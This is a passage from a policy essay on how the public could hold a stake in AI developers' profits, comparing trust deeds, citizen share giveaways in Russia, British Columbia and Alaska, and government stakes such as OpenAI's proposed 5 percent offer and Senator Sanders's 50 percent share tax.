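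The profit threshold may be the worst part of the design. Like the issuers of Argentina's GDP-linked securities and the Celgene rights, the developer would control much of the evidence about whether the threshold had been passed. How much it gained from a dispute would depend on what happened to the shares if profits never passed the threshold. If the deed returned them to the developer in 2060, it would have a very strong incentive to keep profits below that level. With world output at $268 trillion, the threshold would be $2.68 trillion. If the company were worth 20 times its annual profits, the trust's shares would be worth about the same amount. A developer on course for profits of $2.69 trillion could keep those shares for its owners by moving $20 billion of profit into the following year.

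A fixed release date would remove most of this temptation. NTA's agreement required the agent to hand over the stake after notice of a missed deadline or on 31 July 2003, whichever came first. The trust's deed could likewise require the shares to be released when profits passed the threshold, or in 2045 at the latest, and never returned to the developer. The developer could then delay the public's money until 2045 at most, but could not keep it.

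### Courts and legislatures

Courts can change even a well-drafted deed in some cases. Most states have adopted versions of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model law. Under the code, a court can change a charitable trust's purpose if it has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful, and the deed cannot remove this power. A developer might argue, for example, that $2.68 trillion is far more than the named charities could use sensibly. The court would normally have to choose another charitable purpose, so the developer would not get the shares back, but the money might go to causes the developer preferred.

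The code also lets whoever set up a trust ask a court to remove a trustee. Here that would be the developer, so the deed should require the developer to give up this right.

A legislature can go further, as New York's did with Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield. Empire was a nonprofit health insurer that wanted to become a for-profit company to raise capital. It originally planned to put the full value of its assets, as shares and the proceeds of a share sale, into a new health care foundation. The attorney general objected that existing law did not allow the conversion. In 2002 the legislature changed the law to allow it, but directed 95 percent of the value to a state fund and 5 percent to a charity. The governor and legislative leaders appointed the state fund's board. Insurance Journal (2005) put the expected revenue at up to $4 billion, for health programmes and raises for hospital and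 nursing home workers.

The statute also declared the new use to be "as near as may be" to Empire's original purposes, which resembles the test a court applies before it redirects a charity's money. It gave Empire's directors immunity for their part in the conversion. Empire's subscribers sued, along with groups that work with chronically ill people. The attorney general could not argue their side because he had to defend the state's law.

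In *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. State* (Read, 2005), New York's highest court accepted that this was a good reason to let the subscribers sue, but dismissed their case. It held that neither the subscribers nor the public had a property right in Empire's assets, and that nobody had forced Empire to convert. A few months earlier, Horwitz and Fremont-Smith (2005) had argued in *The Common Law Power of the Legislature* that several centuries of common law denied the legislature this power.

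An AI developer and a state could make a similar bargain. The developer might want permission for a merger, and the state might want money for its budget. Both could get what they wanted from a law that sent the trust's income to the state treasury.

The trust would have a stronger legal position than Empire's subscribers did. Empire still owned its assets when the law passed, and the planned foundation had received nothing. Trustees already registered as shareholders could argue that the state was taking their property without compensation. The same New York court had ruled in *Alliance of American Insurers v. Chu* that insurers had property rights in the income of a fund they had paid into, and that the state could not ignore its pledge to them. Charities with a fixed right to the trust's income might be able to make a similar argument.

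Having trustees in three countries would protect the shares less than it seems. If an American court ordered the American trustee to sign a document, the other two could refuse to sign. But a Delaware court could order the company to change the share register it keeps, without any trustee's cooperation, because Delaware law treats a Delaware company's shares as located in Delaware. The trustees could reduce this risk by selling some of the shares over the years and keeping the proceeds abroad, but the public would then own less of the company when the windfall came.

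## What happened when citizens were given shares to keep or sell?

A developer could also give its shares directly to citizens, without trustees, and let them keep or sell the shares. Governments have done this with other assets, under very different rules about selling.

| | Russia, 1992–1994 | British Columbia, 1979 | Alaska, from 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | About 144 million people | People who had lived there for over a year and were Canadian citizens or had applied to be | Alaska Natives alive when the law passed |
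| What each received | A voucher to exchange for shares in a company or fund | Five shares in one resources company | 100 shares in a regional corporation, and 100 more in a village corporation for villagers |
| When they could sell | Immediately | Immediately | Not for 20 years, a limit that Congress later extended |

### Russia's vouchers

In 1992 the Russian state owned nearly all the country's companies and wanted to privatise them quickly. It gave people vouchers with a face value of 10,000 rubles each, or about $25 according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. Holders had until July 1994 to exchange a voucher for shares in their employer, use it to bid for shares at a public auction, or put it into an investment fund. They could also sell it for cash.

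Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who worked on this design as government advisers, explain the reasons for it in *Voucher privatization* (1994). They thought auctioning companies for cash would be more efficient, but few Russians had savings, and voters would not accept cheap sales to former Communist officials, black-market traders and foreigners. A giveaway was more popular and harder to reverse. When a less reform-minded government took office in January 1993, it could not stop the programme without making everyone's vouchers worthless. A company that breaks a bare profit pledge faces no such obstacle, because citizens don't yet hold anything they would lose.

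Within two months, Russia's vouchers were trading 60 percent below face value, at about 4,000 rubles. The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher* compared the price of one to a meal at Pizza Hut. In the poll it reported, 30 percent of Russians had sold their vouchers and 46 percent had invested them. The rest had given them away or done nothing, in equal numbers according to the newspaper's *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization*, an editorial from the programme's last month. The newspaper's *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization* reported that more than 40 million Russians held shares in a company or fund, more than in the United States.

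Most Russians did not sell their vouchers, but many who invested them still did badly. Some unlicensed funds collapsed and their directors disappeared with the money. Funds that did invest had to buy shares at open auctions, while managers and workers bought shares in their own companies more cheaply at closed ones. About 500 active funds collected 23.2 percent of all vouchers but ended up with only 5.7 percent of the shares in privatised companies, according to galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*.

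Control mostly stayed with the managers who had run the companies under Communism. Boycko and colleagues estimate that about 50 percent of the shares went to managers and workers and about 30 percent to outsiders. The government could not have forced the managers out, because they were powerful enough to block the programme. Some also used the vouchers to enrich people close to them. The gas company Gazprom, for example, exchanged vouchers for 10 percent of its own shares and later sold those shares very cheaply to firms owned largely by relatives and associates of its top executives.

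In the "loans-for-shares" auctions of 1995 and 1996, a few bankers acquired large stakes in oil and metal companies from the state, not from citizens who had sold too early. The government pledged its shares in 12 companies as security for loans of about $800 million and did not repay the loans. The lenders then auctioned the shares, usually to themselves. Popular accounts often confuse these auctions with the vouchers.

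Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, values the auctioned stakes at 8 to 10 percent of the Russian stock market at the time. He estimates that the managers of two oil companies, LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, together underpaid by $542 million, about three times as much as the three best-known bankers. Treisman, who had earlier written about the scheme with Shleifer, judges its results more favourably than most. Either way, the auctions are better evidence about the dangers of government ownership than about giving shares to individuals.

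Russians who sold early also missed a large rise in share prices, though they had little way of predicting it. Treisman's figures imply that $10 invested across the Russian market in November 1995 would have fallen to about $6 by September 1998 and then grown to about $350 by May 2008. A small shareholder might have received much less, because the new owners of some oil companies issued extra shares to dilute minority shareholders' stakes.

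### Five free shares in British Columbia

British Columbia gave its residents shares in a single company. Premier Bill Bennett wanted to move state-owned companies into private hands, and in 1977 his government created the British Columbia Resources Investment Corporation. The corporation took over the province's stakes in pulp, timber and gas companies, along with a large oil and gas licence, and gave the province 15 million shares in return. In 1979 Bennett offered five of these shares free to each eligible resident. Residents could also buy up to 5,000 new shares each from the corporation at $6 a share.

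According to BCBusiness' *1970s*, 87 percent of residents took the free shares, and they spent $487 million on additional ones. Bennett had told the legislature that "this experience with ownership will encourage them to buy more". The province kept 4.7 percent of the company, according to Smordal's (1980) thesis on public enterprise in British Columbia. The free shares made up only about 11 percent of the company, while the shares residents bought made up about 84 percent.

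Selling about 81 million new shares at $6 diluted the free ones. The company's book value fell from $11.16 a share to about $6.80, ignoring the costs of the sale. The book value of five free shares therefore fell from about $56 to $34, and the difference went to residents who could afford to buy more.

Under the *Resource Investment Corporation Act* (1979), the free shares also carried no vote. They came as bearer certificates, which belong to whoever holds the paper. Smordal explains that voting required 100 registered shares, so someone with five free ones would have had to buy 95 more for $570. When a member of the legislature asked for a vote for everyone with free shares, the minister replied that this would be administratively impractical, according to the record of the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *1979 Legislative Session* (1979).

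To keep ownership broad, the law limited most investors to 1 percent of the voting shares, and mutual and pension funds to 3 percent. These limits made it hard for a rich buyer to take over the company, but they also left no private owner with a large enough stake to supervise the directors. In October 1979 the board still consisted of the six people Bennett's government had originally appointed.

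The company soon went beyond passively holding investments and became what KnowBC's *BC Resources Investment Corp* describes as an operating company "with large ambitions". Its share price reached $9 in early 1980, then fell below $4 by the autumn of 1982 and below $3 in 1984. In 1995 the company, by then called Westar Group, wiped out the old shares in a consolidation.

A resident who sold five free shares at the peak got $45, while one who kept them to the end lost everything except any dividends along the way. The owner of an average Russian share, by contrast, would have done better by waiting. Residents who bought more shares lost their own savings, and they might never have invested if the government had not promoted the company by giving shares away.

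### Why poorer owners sell first

A poor owner can have good reason to sell early, even at a price that looks very low. Suppose a share will pay $100 in ten years and nothing before then. An investor who wants a return of 8 percent a year would pay up to $46 for it now. A citizen who owes money at 30 percent interest would gain by selling for anything above about $7 and using the money to pay down the debt. Any price between $7 and $46 benefits both. Shares will therefore tend to move from people in debt to people with savings, even if nobody cheats or misjudges what the shares are worth.

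The price citizens get when they sell depends largely on how many buyers compete. Boycko and colleagues defended free trading in Russia on these grounds. They argued that people who can check the price in several places should get a reasonably fair one, while a ban on trading would push them into an illegal market with fewer buyers and worse prices.

Competition is less helpful if only insiders know what the company is worth. If its managers expect the share to pay $300 in ten years, it is worth about $139 to them now. But if everyone else expects $100, the managers can outbid them by offering slightly more than $46. Boycko and colleagues thought that even large investors in Russia's early auctions had no idea what the companies were worth, so inside knowledge may not have been the main problem there. It would probably matter more at an AI developer, whose staff can test a new model months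 before the public hears about it.

Early selling would also make shares less useful as insurance against losing work to AI. Citizens with few savings are the most likely to sell in an ordinary year, and if they lost their jobs later, they would have the least to live on and would no longer own the shares.

When millions of citizens sell their shares, a few buyers can also gain control of the company. Individual sellers have little reason to consider this, because one person's sale of five shares makes no difference to who controls it.

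A ban on sales keeps ownership broad, but the poorest owners lose the most. The citizen in the example would hold a share worth $7 to them, although an investor would have paid up to $46 for it. They could not borrow against the share either, because a lender could not sell it if they failed to repay.

### Alaska's ban on sales

The longest test of such a ban comes from Alaska. In 1971 the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples by transferring about 40 million acres and $962.5 million to 12 new regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations that Alaska Natives would own. Shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years, after which the shares were to become freely tradable.

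Congress changed the rules before the 20 years were up. Under *Public Law 100-241* (1988), the ban continues at each corporation until its shareholders vote to end it. *ANCSA at 35* (2007) says the extension was meant to keep the corporations in Native ownership. Opponents objected that the original law had assured shareholders they could sell at a fair value from 1991, and that the new voting procedure was complex and burdensome. The rule is still in force, and a corporation's board can call a vote on ending the ban at most once every five years, according to PolicyRisk's *§1629c Duration of alienability restrictions*.

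The ban has worked as intended. *Issuing New Stock in Ancsa Corporations* reports that none of the corporations has opened its shares to outside buyers, and that all 12 regional corporations and nine of the village ones were among Alaska's 49 largest companies by revenue in 2016. Shareholders receive dividends, scholarships and jobs, and elders receive special payments. But revenue is a poor measure of what shareholders receive, and the ranking leaves out about 200 smaller village corporations.

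Native shareholders have kept control partly because of a rule on inheritance. Under *P.L. 92–203* (1971), as later amended, shares lose their voting rights when they pass to someone who is neither a Native nor a descendant of a Native. The voting rights return if the shares later pass to a Native or a descendant.

Shareholders have difficulty cashing out. If a vote to end the ban on selling shares fails, those who voted to end it can ask the corporation to buy their shares. But the corporation has to do so only if shareholders, whose company would pay for the purchases, approved them at the same time as the vote.

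The ban has also made it harder for younger people to become owners. Those born after the law passed on 18 December 1971 received no shares and cannot buy any, so they have to inherit them, receive them as a gift from a close relative, or wait for the corporation to issue new ones. According to *ANCSA*, a page by the regional corporation Chugach, the 1988 changes allowed corporations to issue shares to descendants, elders and people left out of the original distribution.

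But new shares dilute the old ones. If a corporation with 5,000 shareholders gave 5,000 descendants the same number of shares each, every existing owner's percentage would halve. An AI developer that gave unsellable shares to every adult alive today would also have to choose, within a generation, between leaving out people born later and reducing everyone else's stake to include them.

### Between free sale and a ban

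Several designs restrict sales without banning them, or limit the damage a bad decision can do. Poland planned to put 60 percent of the shares in each of about 400 companies into ten investment funds and give every citizen a tradable share in each fund. One fund would hold 33 percent of a company and the other nine 3 percent each, so every company would have an owner with reason to supervise its managers. A citizen could still sell too early, but would not depend on a single company as British Columbia's residents did. Russia rejected this model partly because its planners feared that the funds would grow close to the government and lobby for subsidies instead of pressing companies to improve.

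Czechoslovakia banned trading in vouchers, so people could not legally sell their claim before an auction had given them a first idea of what a company was worth. It issued the vouchers in points instead of money, so they could not embarrass the government by falling below face value, as Russia's did.

Estonia sometimes sold control of a company to one investor, then exchanged vouchers for minority stakes. World Bank evaluators later thought the Bank should have promoted this method more widely, because a committed owner makes the company, and therefore the citizens' shares, more likely to keep their value. But citizens have little defence against a bad controlling owner, like the public fund that owns 10 percent of a company while its founder owns 70 percent.

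In the 1990s, the economist John Roemer proposed that citizens should be able to trade shares only for other shares. Every adult would receive an equal number of coupons that they could spend on shares but not exchange for money. Owners would collect dividends in cash, and their holdings would return to the state when they died. Poor citizens could then trade away shares in a failing company without selling their stake to the rich. But they could still turn their stake into cash by trading for shares in a company that was selling its assets and paying out the proceeds as dividends. The plan would also offer little choice if only one or two AI developers took part.

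An age limit on sales is simpler. British Columbia let people sell their shares from the age of 16, and a developer could set the age at 30 or 40 instead. This would make a small number of shares sellable each year, whereas Alaska's original rule would have ended the ban on sales for everyone on the same day. That gave buyers a date to prepare for and Congress a reason to step in. However, an age limit doesn't help a 25-year-old who urgently needs money or protect anyone already above the limit.

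Citizens could also receive a right to dividends that they cannot sell, as Alaska residents do through yearly payments from the state's Permanent Fund. This gives them regular cash without the risk of selling too early, but no asset to sell in an emergency or leave to their children.

### Individual or collective ownership?

RadicalxChange argues from the Russian case that the public should hold its AI shares collectively, in a form that is hard to sell. It says that well-connected buyers got the shares away from ordinary Russians "within weeks", and that corrupt auctions then helped create an oligarchy. This account merges two separate events. Most people did not sell their vouchers, and the 1995 auctions transferred shares that the government had kept. The government, a collective owner that needed money, lost its stake in some of the country's most valuable companies, so the case also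 counts against collective ownership when nobody can stop the people in charge from selling. RadicalxChange accepts that collective funds become less trustworthy as they grow and that a government fund invites political capture.

The opposite view is that citizens will benefit reliably only if they own the assets themselves, an idea often called universal basic capital. Scott Stanford, in an opinion piece for The Information, complains that every current proposal leaves the shares with the government and that none explains how a citizen would receive a dollar. He overstates this, since the Sanders bill would pay every American a dividend. But his distrust of government funds has some basis. Boycko and colleagues thought Russians would have been right to expect officials to steal the money if the state had sold its companies and put the proceeds into social funds.

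A 5% stake in a developer worth $500 billion would be worth $25 billion, or $100 for each of 250 million American adults. Few people would study a merger proposal or go to court over $100, and many would sell. Distribution costs also matter when stakes are this small. British Columbia paid banks and other institutions $5 for each application they processed, for shares worth $30 at the offer price. A single trustee holding the whole $25 billion could afford lawyers and vote the shares as a block.

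These arguments favor keeping the votes together, but the money could still go to individuals. A trustee could vote all the shares while each citizen held an account in their own name and received the dividends directly. Citizens could sell their claims back to the trust at a published price, but not to outside investors. This would let them raise cash in an emergency without helping anyone gain control of the developer. But the trust would need its own cash to buy the claims, and an independent valuer would have to set the price while the developer's shares were unlisted. A citizen who sold just before a breakthrough would still miss most of the gain, though it would go to the other citizens rather than a private buyer.

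## Can a government hold the public's stake securely?

A government can take shares as a tax instead of waiting for developers to offer them, and it can hold a far larger stake than any charity is likely to receive. But a later government can change the laws that protect the stake. Two American proposals from 2026 would have the government hold the public's shares. Under one, OpenAI would donate about 5 percent of its shares to a public fund. Under the other, Senator Sanders's bill, the Treasury would receive half of every large AI company.

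### OpenAI's offer

Sam Altman first pitched a government stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026, OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a "public wealth fund" that would receive donated shares from AI companies and pass the gains on to citizens. On 2 July, Reuters' *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. At the March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $42.6 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026), or roughly $125 for each American.

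The talks do not seem to have produced a signed agreement over the summer. In July, a person familiar with them told Axios they were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*). In late August, *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) still described Altman and Trump as offering their own visions of a fund. OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, but Anthropic's October plan sends its 5 percent to its own subsidiary.

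Much of the offer was still undecided in July, including who would run the fund and whether its shares would carry votes. The OpenAI Foundation would have to approve any shares that carried votes on directors. OpenAI could probably issue shares without those votes without its approval, and the Foundation's stake would fall from about 22.3 to 21.2 percent.

The government's authority to accept the shares is also unclear. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for doing so, and Axios expects a deal to need an act of Congress. Even if officials could accept the shares without Congress, the US Constitution requires Congress to appropriate money before it leaves the Treasury.

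A donation has one clear legal advantage, since a company that gives its shares away can hardly complain of confiscation. But the company and the president would set the terms. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose idea Sanders adopted, expect poor terms, either shares without votes or a revenue-sharing contract that this administration or the next could undo. They call the arrangement a bribe to stall regulation. That is a harsh reading of an offer whose terms nobody has published, but the company would be negotiating with the officials who regulate it.

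### What the government got from Intel

The American government's 2025 stake in the chipmaker Intel is the best guide to what such a deal might contain. Under the terms Intel announced that August, the government put in $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to the company under earlier programmes but not yet paid. In return it received 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9 percent of Intel.

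The government took no board seat and no special information rights, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a five-year warrant for another 5 percent at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its chip-manufacturing business. This condition penalises Intel for a sale the government wants to prevent and is unrelated to any windfall.

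Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, value the government's stake at five times what it paid, which would be about $45 billion. Some of that gain came from a general rise in chip stocks. But no citizen has a claim on any of it. The government can sell the shares, and the money would go into the federal budget like any other receipt.

Wilkins and Tucker favour public ownership and point out that government bodies own all or part of Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel. They object that the public had almost no say in the Intel deal or in the later shareholding deals with more than two dozen companies. For Intel, the Trump administration could convert grants made under an existing law, the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, but it has no comparable grants to convert into shares of OpenAI.

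### Half of every class of shares

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would leave nothing to negotiate. It would require any company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of every class. AI revenue covers money from data centres, chips, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The shares would go into a fund, and a seven-member commission would vote them.

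If the company later issued more shares to anyone else, it would have to give the fund the same number. The table follows a company that starts with 100 shares.

| | Private owners | Public fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| After the tax | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| After the company gives its staff 20 new shares | 120 | 120 | 240 |

The original owners still have their 100 shares, but these are now only about 42 percent of the company. Without the matching shares, the staff award would have cut the fund's stake to about 45 percent.

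This is a top-up right on half the company. Like the 5 percent version, it works as a charge on all the money the company raises by selling shares, but the charge is 50 percent. On OpenAI's $122 billion funding round of March 2026, the charge would have been $61 billion. Developers would have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares.

The bill also blocks several of the evasions that work against a small shareholder. A company could not reduce what it owes by buying back shares first. It also could not refuse on the grounds that its charter caps the number of shares or requires a shareholder vote, because the bill orders it to issue the shares "notwithstanding any provision" of its charter. Juniper's merger and the Hazeletts' reverse split both relied on state company law, which a federal statute can override.

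If the Treasury took half of every class of OpenAI's shares, the OpenAI Foundation could no longer choose the board alone. The Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which appoint the directors, and the Treasury would receive as many of these as the Foundation has. The Foundation's ordinary stake would also halve, to about 11 percent. If a developer had already given shares to the public, the Treasury's stake would dilute those shares along with everyone else's.

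With half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the bill guarantees board seats for the fund, but the text only requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. If the private shareholders all voted together, neither side could outvote the other. They would rarely do so, so the fund would usually win votes.

A company that underpaid the tax would face a penalty that seems meant to raise the public's stake to 60 percent. In the example, it would owe 150 shares instead of 100. But a company that filed no tax return at all might face a smaller penalty, because the bill puts the 60 percent penalty in a part of the tax code that generally applies only when the taxpayer has filed a return. The company would then owe the original 50 percent plus a separate $1 million fine for not filing.

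The rules against moving abroad also have an exception, for groups with substantial business in their new country. If a foreign company took over an American developer, US tax law would normally still treat the foreign company as American if the developer's old shareholders owned more than half of it. The same would apply if its managers stayed in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. A developer might escape these rules by moving a large part of its laboratories and data centres, but not by only changing its address.

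### Profits that bypass the shares

The bill defines "equity interests" as stock or, for a partnership, a share in its capital or profits. Debt does not meet this definition, even if the amount the lender receives depends on the company's profits.

Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year, and the founder holds notes that pay 80 percent of its profits. The founder receives $80 billion, and the fund's half of the remaining $20 billion is $10 billion instead of $50 billion. Courts sometimes treat such debt as disguised shares for tax purposes, and the bill lets the Treasury write detailed rules. Naming profit-linked debt in the definition would still be safer, because a developer could issue the notes before the tax took effect.

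Profits could also move to companies that use AI without selling it. The bill covers any business that develops, distributes or sells a large model. If the founder licensed such a model to a sister company that resold it, the sister company would owe half its shares once its AI revenue passed $200 million. This is an improvement on the 10 percent fund whose founder licensed away the model. But a hedge fund or drug company that only used the model would owe nothing. The bill would stop the developer from sharing directors or running joint ventures with such a company, but not from selling to it cheaply, so the fund's directors would have to notice the deal and oppose it.

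Even if no one cheats, profits could still end up outside the companies in which the public holds a stake. *Brief #12* from Windfall Trust, a group that works on sharing AI's gains, raises the possibility that they go to the developers' suppliers or to businesses that adopt AI. The Sanders bill covers chip makers and data centre owners, so the larger gap is the businesses that adopt AI. The brief suggests holding a wider range of stocks.

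The timetable may be the bill's weakest point for companies with businesses besides AI. The bill gives a company such as Google 90 days to split off its AI business, and taxes only the part it splits off. Under one clause, no tax is due until the split is complete, but under another, the separated company is taxed by the deadline at the latest. If Google missed the deadline, there would be no separated company, and the bill does not make clear who would owe the shares.

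### A tax or a taking?

The bill's opponents would first challenge it in court. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without "just compensation". If a court found that the bill did this, the government would have to pay the fair value of the shares, which Sanders's office estimates at $7 trillion.

The law professor Ilya Somin thinks Sanders' plan to take stock from AI firms is clearly unconstitutional. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that stock is property and that seizing it is a taking even if the government calls it a tax. Otherwise, the government could take half of anyone's house by calling it a tax payable in land. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up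 a small part of a roof for a cable box. He also stresses control, which is a large part of ownership and which Sanders openly wants.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that Congress can collect taxes in shares, by analogy with a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The state used the shells to rebuild the oyster beds of the Chesapeake Bay, and the Court treated them as ordinary articles of commerce, like money.

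The oyster case shows that a tax need not be in cash, but Maryland got no vote in the oyster business, so the case doesn't answer Somin's point about control. Still, courts very rarely treat a tax as a taking, and nobody would lose a share under the bill, although each share would be worth about half as much. Somin accepts that the line between a tax and a taking can be fuzzy. Shares without votes would weaken his argument, but Sanders would lose half of what he wants from the bill.

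The tax could also be challenged as a "direct" tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population. California has about 12 percent of Americans, so it could bear only about 12 percent of such a tax, although several of the largest AI companies are there. The bill calls its tax an excise on AI activity to avoid this rule. In their earlier article, *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect lawsuits on both grounds and note that nobody is certain how far the rule on direct taxes reaches.

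### Getting cash out of the fund

Winning in court would secure the shares but not the payments. Under the bill, 5 percent of the fund's average value is "authorized to be appropriated" each year, which only allows Congress to vote the money later. If Congress voted nothing, it would break no law, and the fund would keep growing.

According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 5 percent of $7 trillion, or about $350 billion, would pay every American more than $1,000 a year. In Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders said company dividends would cover this, though he admitted that many AI companies make no profit. The fund would receive half of all dividends, so the companies would have to pay out a total of about $700 billion a year.

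The alternative is to sell shares. Roll Call reports that the fund could not do this, but the bill says only that no payment "shall require" a sale, which seems to leave the choice to the commission. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who support the bill, expect regular sales.

If a public fund sold 5 percent of its shares each year, the total value of its remaining shares would still grow as long as the share price rose by more than about 5.3 percent a year. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, is therefore too pessimistic about the money when he worries that a fund that pays for its spending by selling shares would eventually have nothing left. His worry is justified for the fund's voting power, since a 50 percent stake would fall to about 30 percent after ten years and 18 percent after twenty.

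The two professors also suggest, according to Windfall Trust, that the fund could borrow against its shares instead of selling them. If it borrowed $350 billion a year, it would owe $3.5 trillion after ten years, before interest. If AI stocks then fell sharply, its lenders could force it to sell shares at low prices.

### What Alaska's constitution protects

Alaska has run a public wealth fund for 50 years, and its experience shows that the safety of a fund's assets is a separate matter from the safety of its payments. In 1976, voters added the Alaska Permanent Fund to the state constitution to save part of the state's oil money. At least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues must go into the fund, and the state may use the principal only for investments that produce income. Changing these rules requires a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature and approval by a majority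 of voters. The fund now holds more than $89 billion.

The yearly dividend to residents has no such protection. An ordinary state law sets it by a formula based on the fund's earnings. In 2016, with oil prices low and the budget in deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, which left each resident with $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the law required the money to be transferred automatically, so the governor had nothing to veto.

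In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to reserve revenue in advance for one purpose, so that each legislature can decide how to spend what it has. The 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund, but the court held that the exemption does not cover dividends paid out of it. The legislature therefore has to appropriate the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it, whatever amount the formula produces.

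The dividend has since depended on each year's budget negotiations. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the Sanders bill, which cites these payments in its opening findings as evidence that such funds work. The 2022 figure included a one-off payment of $662 for energy costs, but even without it the dividend fell by more than 60 percent in three years. It fell because legislators chose to spend more of the fund's earnings on public services, not because the fund had run short. That may have been reasonable, but residents had no legal way to stop it.

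Payments from the Sanders fund would be no safer than Alaska's dividend, because Congress would decide them every year. The fund's assets would be less safe than Alaska's, because nothing in the US Constitution would protect the shares. A later Congress could, by passing an ordinary law, sell them to reduce the national debt, hand them back to the companies, or spend them on something else. Calling the fund a "trust fund" would not protect the shares, because Congress can change the terms of a federal trust fund. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers have no property right in future Social Security benefits that would stop Congress from changing them.

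An amendment to the US Constitution could protect the shares as Alaska's does, but it normally needs two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states. Giving the shares to private owners would be easier. The Fifth Amendment clause that Somin uses against the bill protects citizens and private trustees as well as AI companies. If Congress gave citizens shares outright, a later Congress would have to compensate them for taking the shares back. Axios mentions one way to give citizens the shares from OpenAI's donation, through "Trump accounts", a new type of investment account for children. The clause would not protect a fund that the government owns, because the government would be spending its own property.

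Control of the fund could change even sooner than the law. Under the bill, commissioners would serve five-year terms, at most four of the seven could belong to one party, and the president would have to choose them from congressional leaders' lists. He could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has been weakening this kind of protection. It struck down the protection for the single director of a consumer finance agency in 2020, and in 2025 it let Trump keep dismissed members of two independent boards out of office while they sued. The 2025 order treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as a special case. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the commission is modelled on the Federal Reserve, so its defenders would presumably ask for the same exception.

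### An owner that also regulates

In July, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would gain or lose money from that decision.

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, an essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders predict that a government with a large stake would loosen rules, suppress competitors and push AI into places where it does not belong. If the chipmaker Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the public's stake would double too, so the fund's managers would want chip sales as much as any other investor. Schneier and Sanders think this is reason enough to look for something better than public shares. They also suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect favourable policies worth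 more than the shares.

Their main example is Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They argue that these stakes have not made the companies greener, and that Norway's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. The example is weaker than it looks, because Norway would depend on oil even if the fund owned no oil shares. The country pumps oil, taxes the profits at 78 percent, and owns two thirds of its national oil company, Equinor, outside the fund. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, puts the fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each Norwegian. The fund reduces the country's dependence on oil by investing in thousands of companies around the world, whereas a fund holding only AI shares would tie the public's money to one industry.

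Schneier and his co-author would rather tax the companies, for example on the electricity their data centres use. But a government that depends on such a tax also wants more data centres. Avi-Yonah notes that the economist Dean Baker has long argued that the ordinary corporate tax already works like a 21 percent stake. The table shows how much of each extra dollar of profit would reach the government if the company paid the full tax and distributed the rest to its shareholders.

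| What the government has | Its share of each extra dollar of profit |
|---|---|
| The 21 percent corporate tax | 21 cents |
| The tax and 5 percent of the shares | 25 cents |
| The tax and 50 percent of the shares | 60.5 cents |

By this measure, OpenAI's offer would add little to a conflict of interest that already exists, while the Sanders bill would nearly triple it. Share prices also react faster than tax revenue. If a new safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10 percent, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion at once, and voters would notice their yearly payment drop by about $100 a person.

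Even a small stake can distort policy if the government owns part of one company and none of its rivals. Windfall Trust warns that officials might then protect OpenAI from its competitors and new entrants. Two former officials who had run the chip subsidy programme raised the same worry about Intel, asking whether policymakers would now act "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders" (quoted in Avi-Yonah).

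The case for votes and board seats begins with the limits of ordinary regulation. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that regulators tend to react after something has gone wrong, while owners can see inside the company and object to a plan before the company carries it out. This is a serious advantage with AI, because outsiders often learn what a model can do only after its release.

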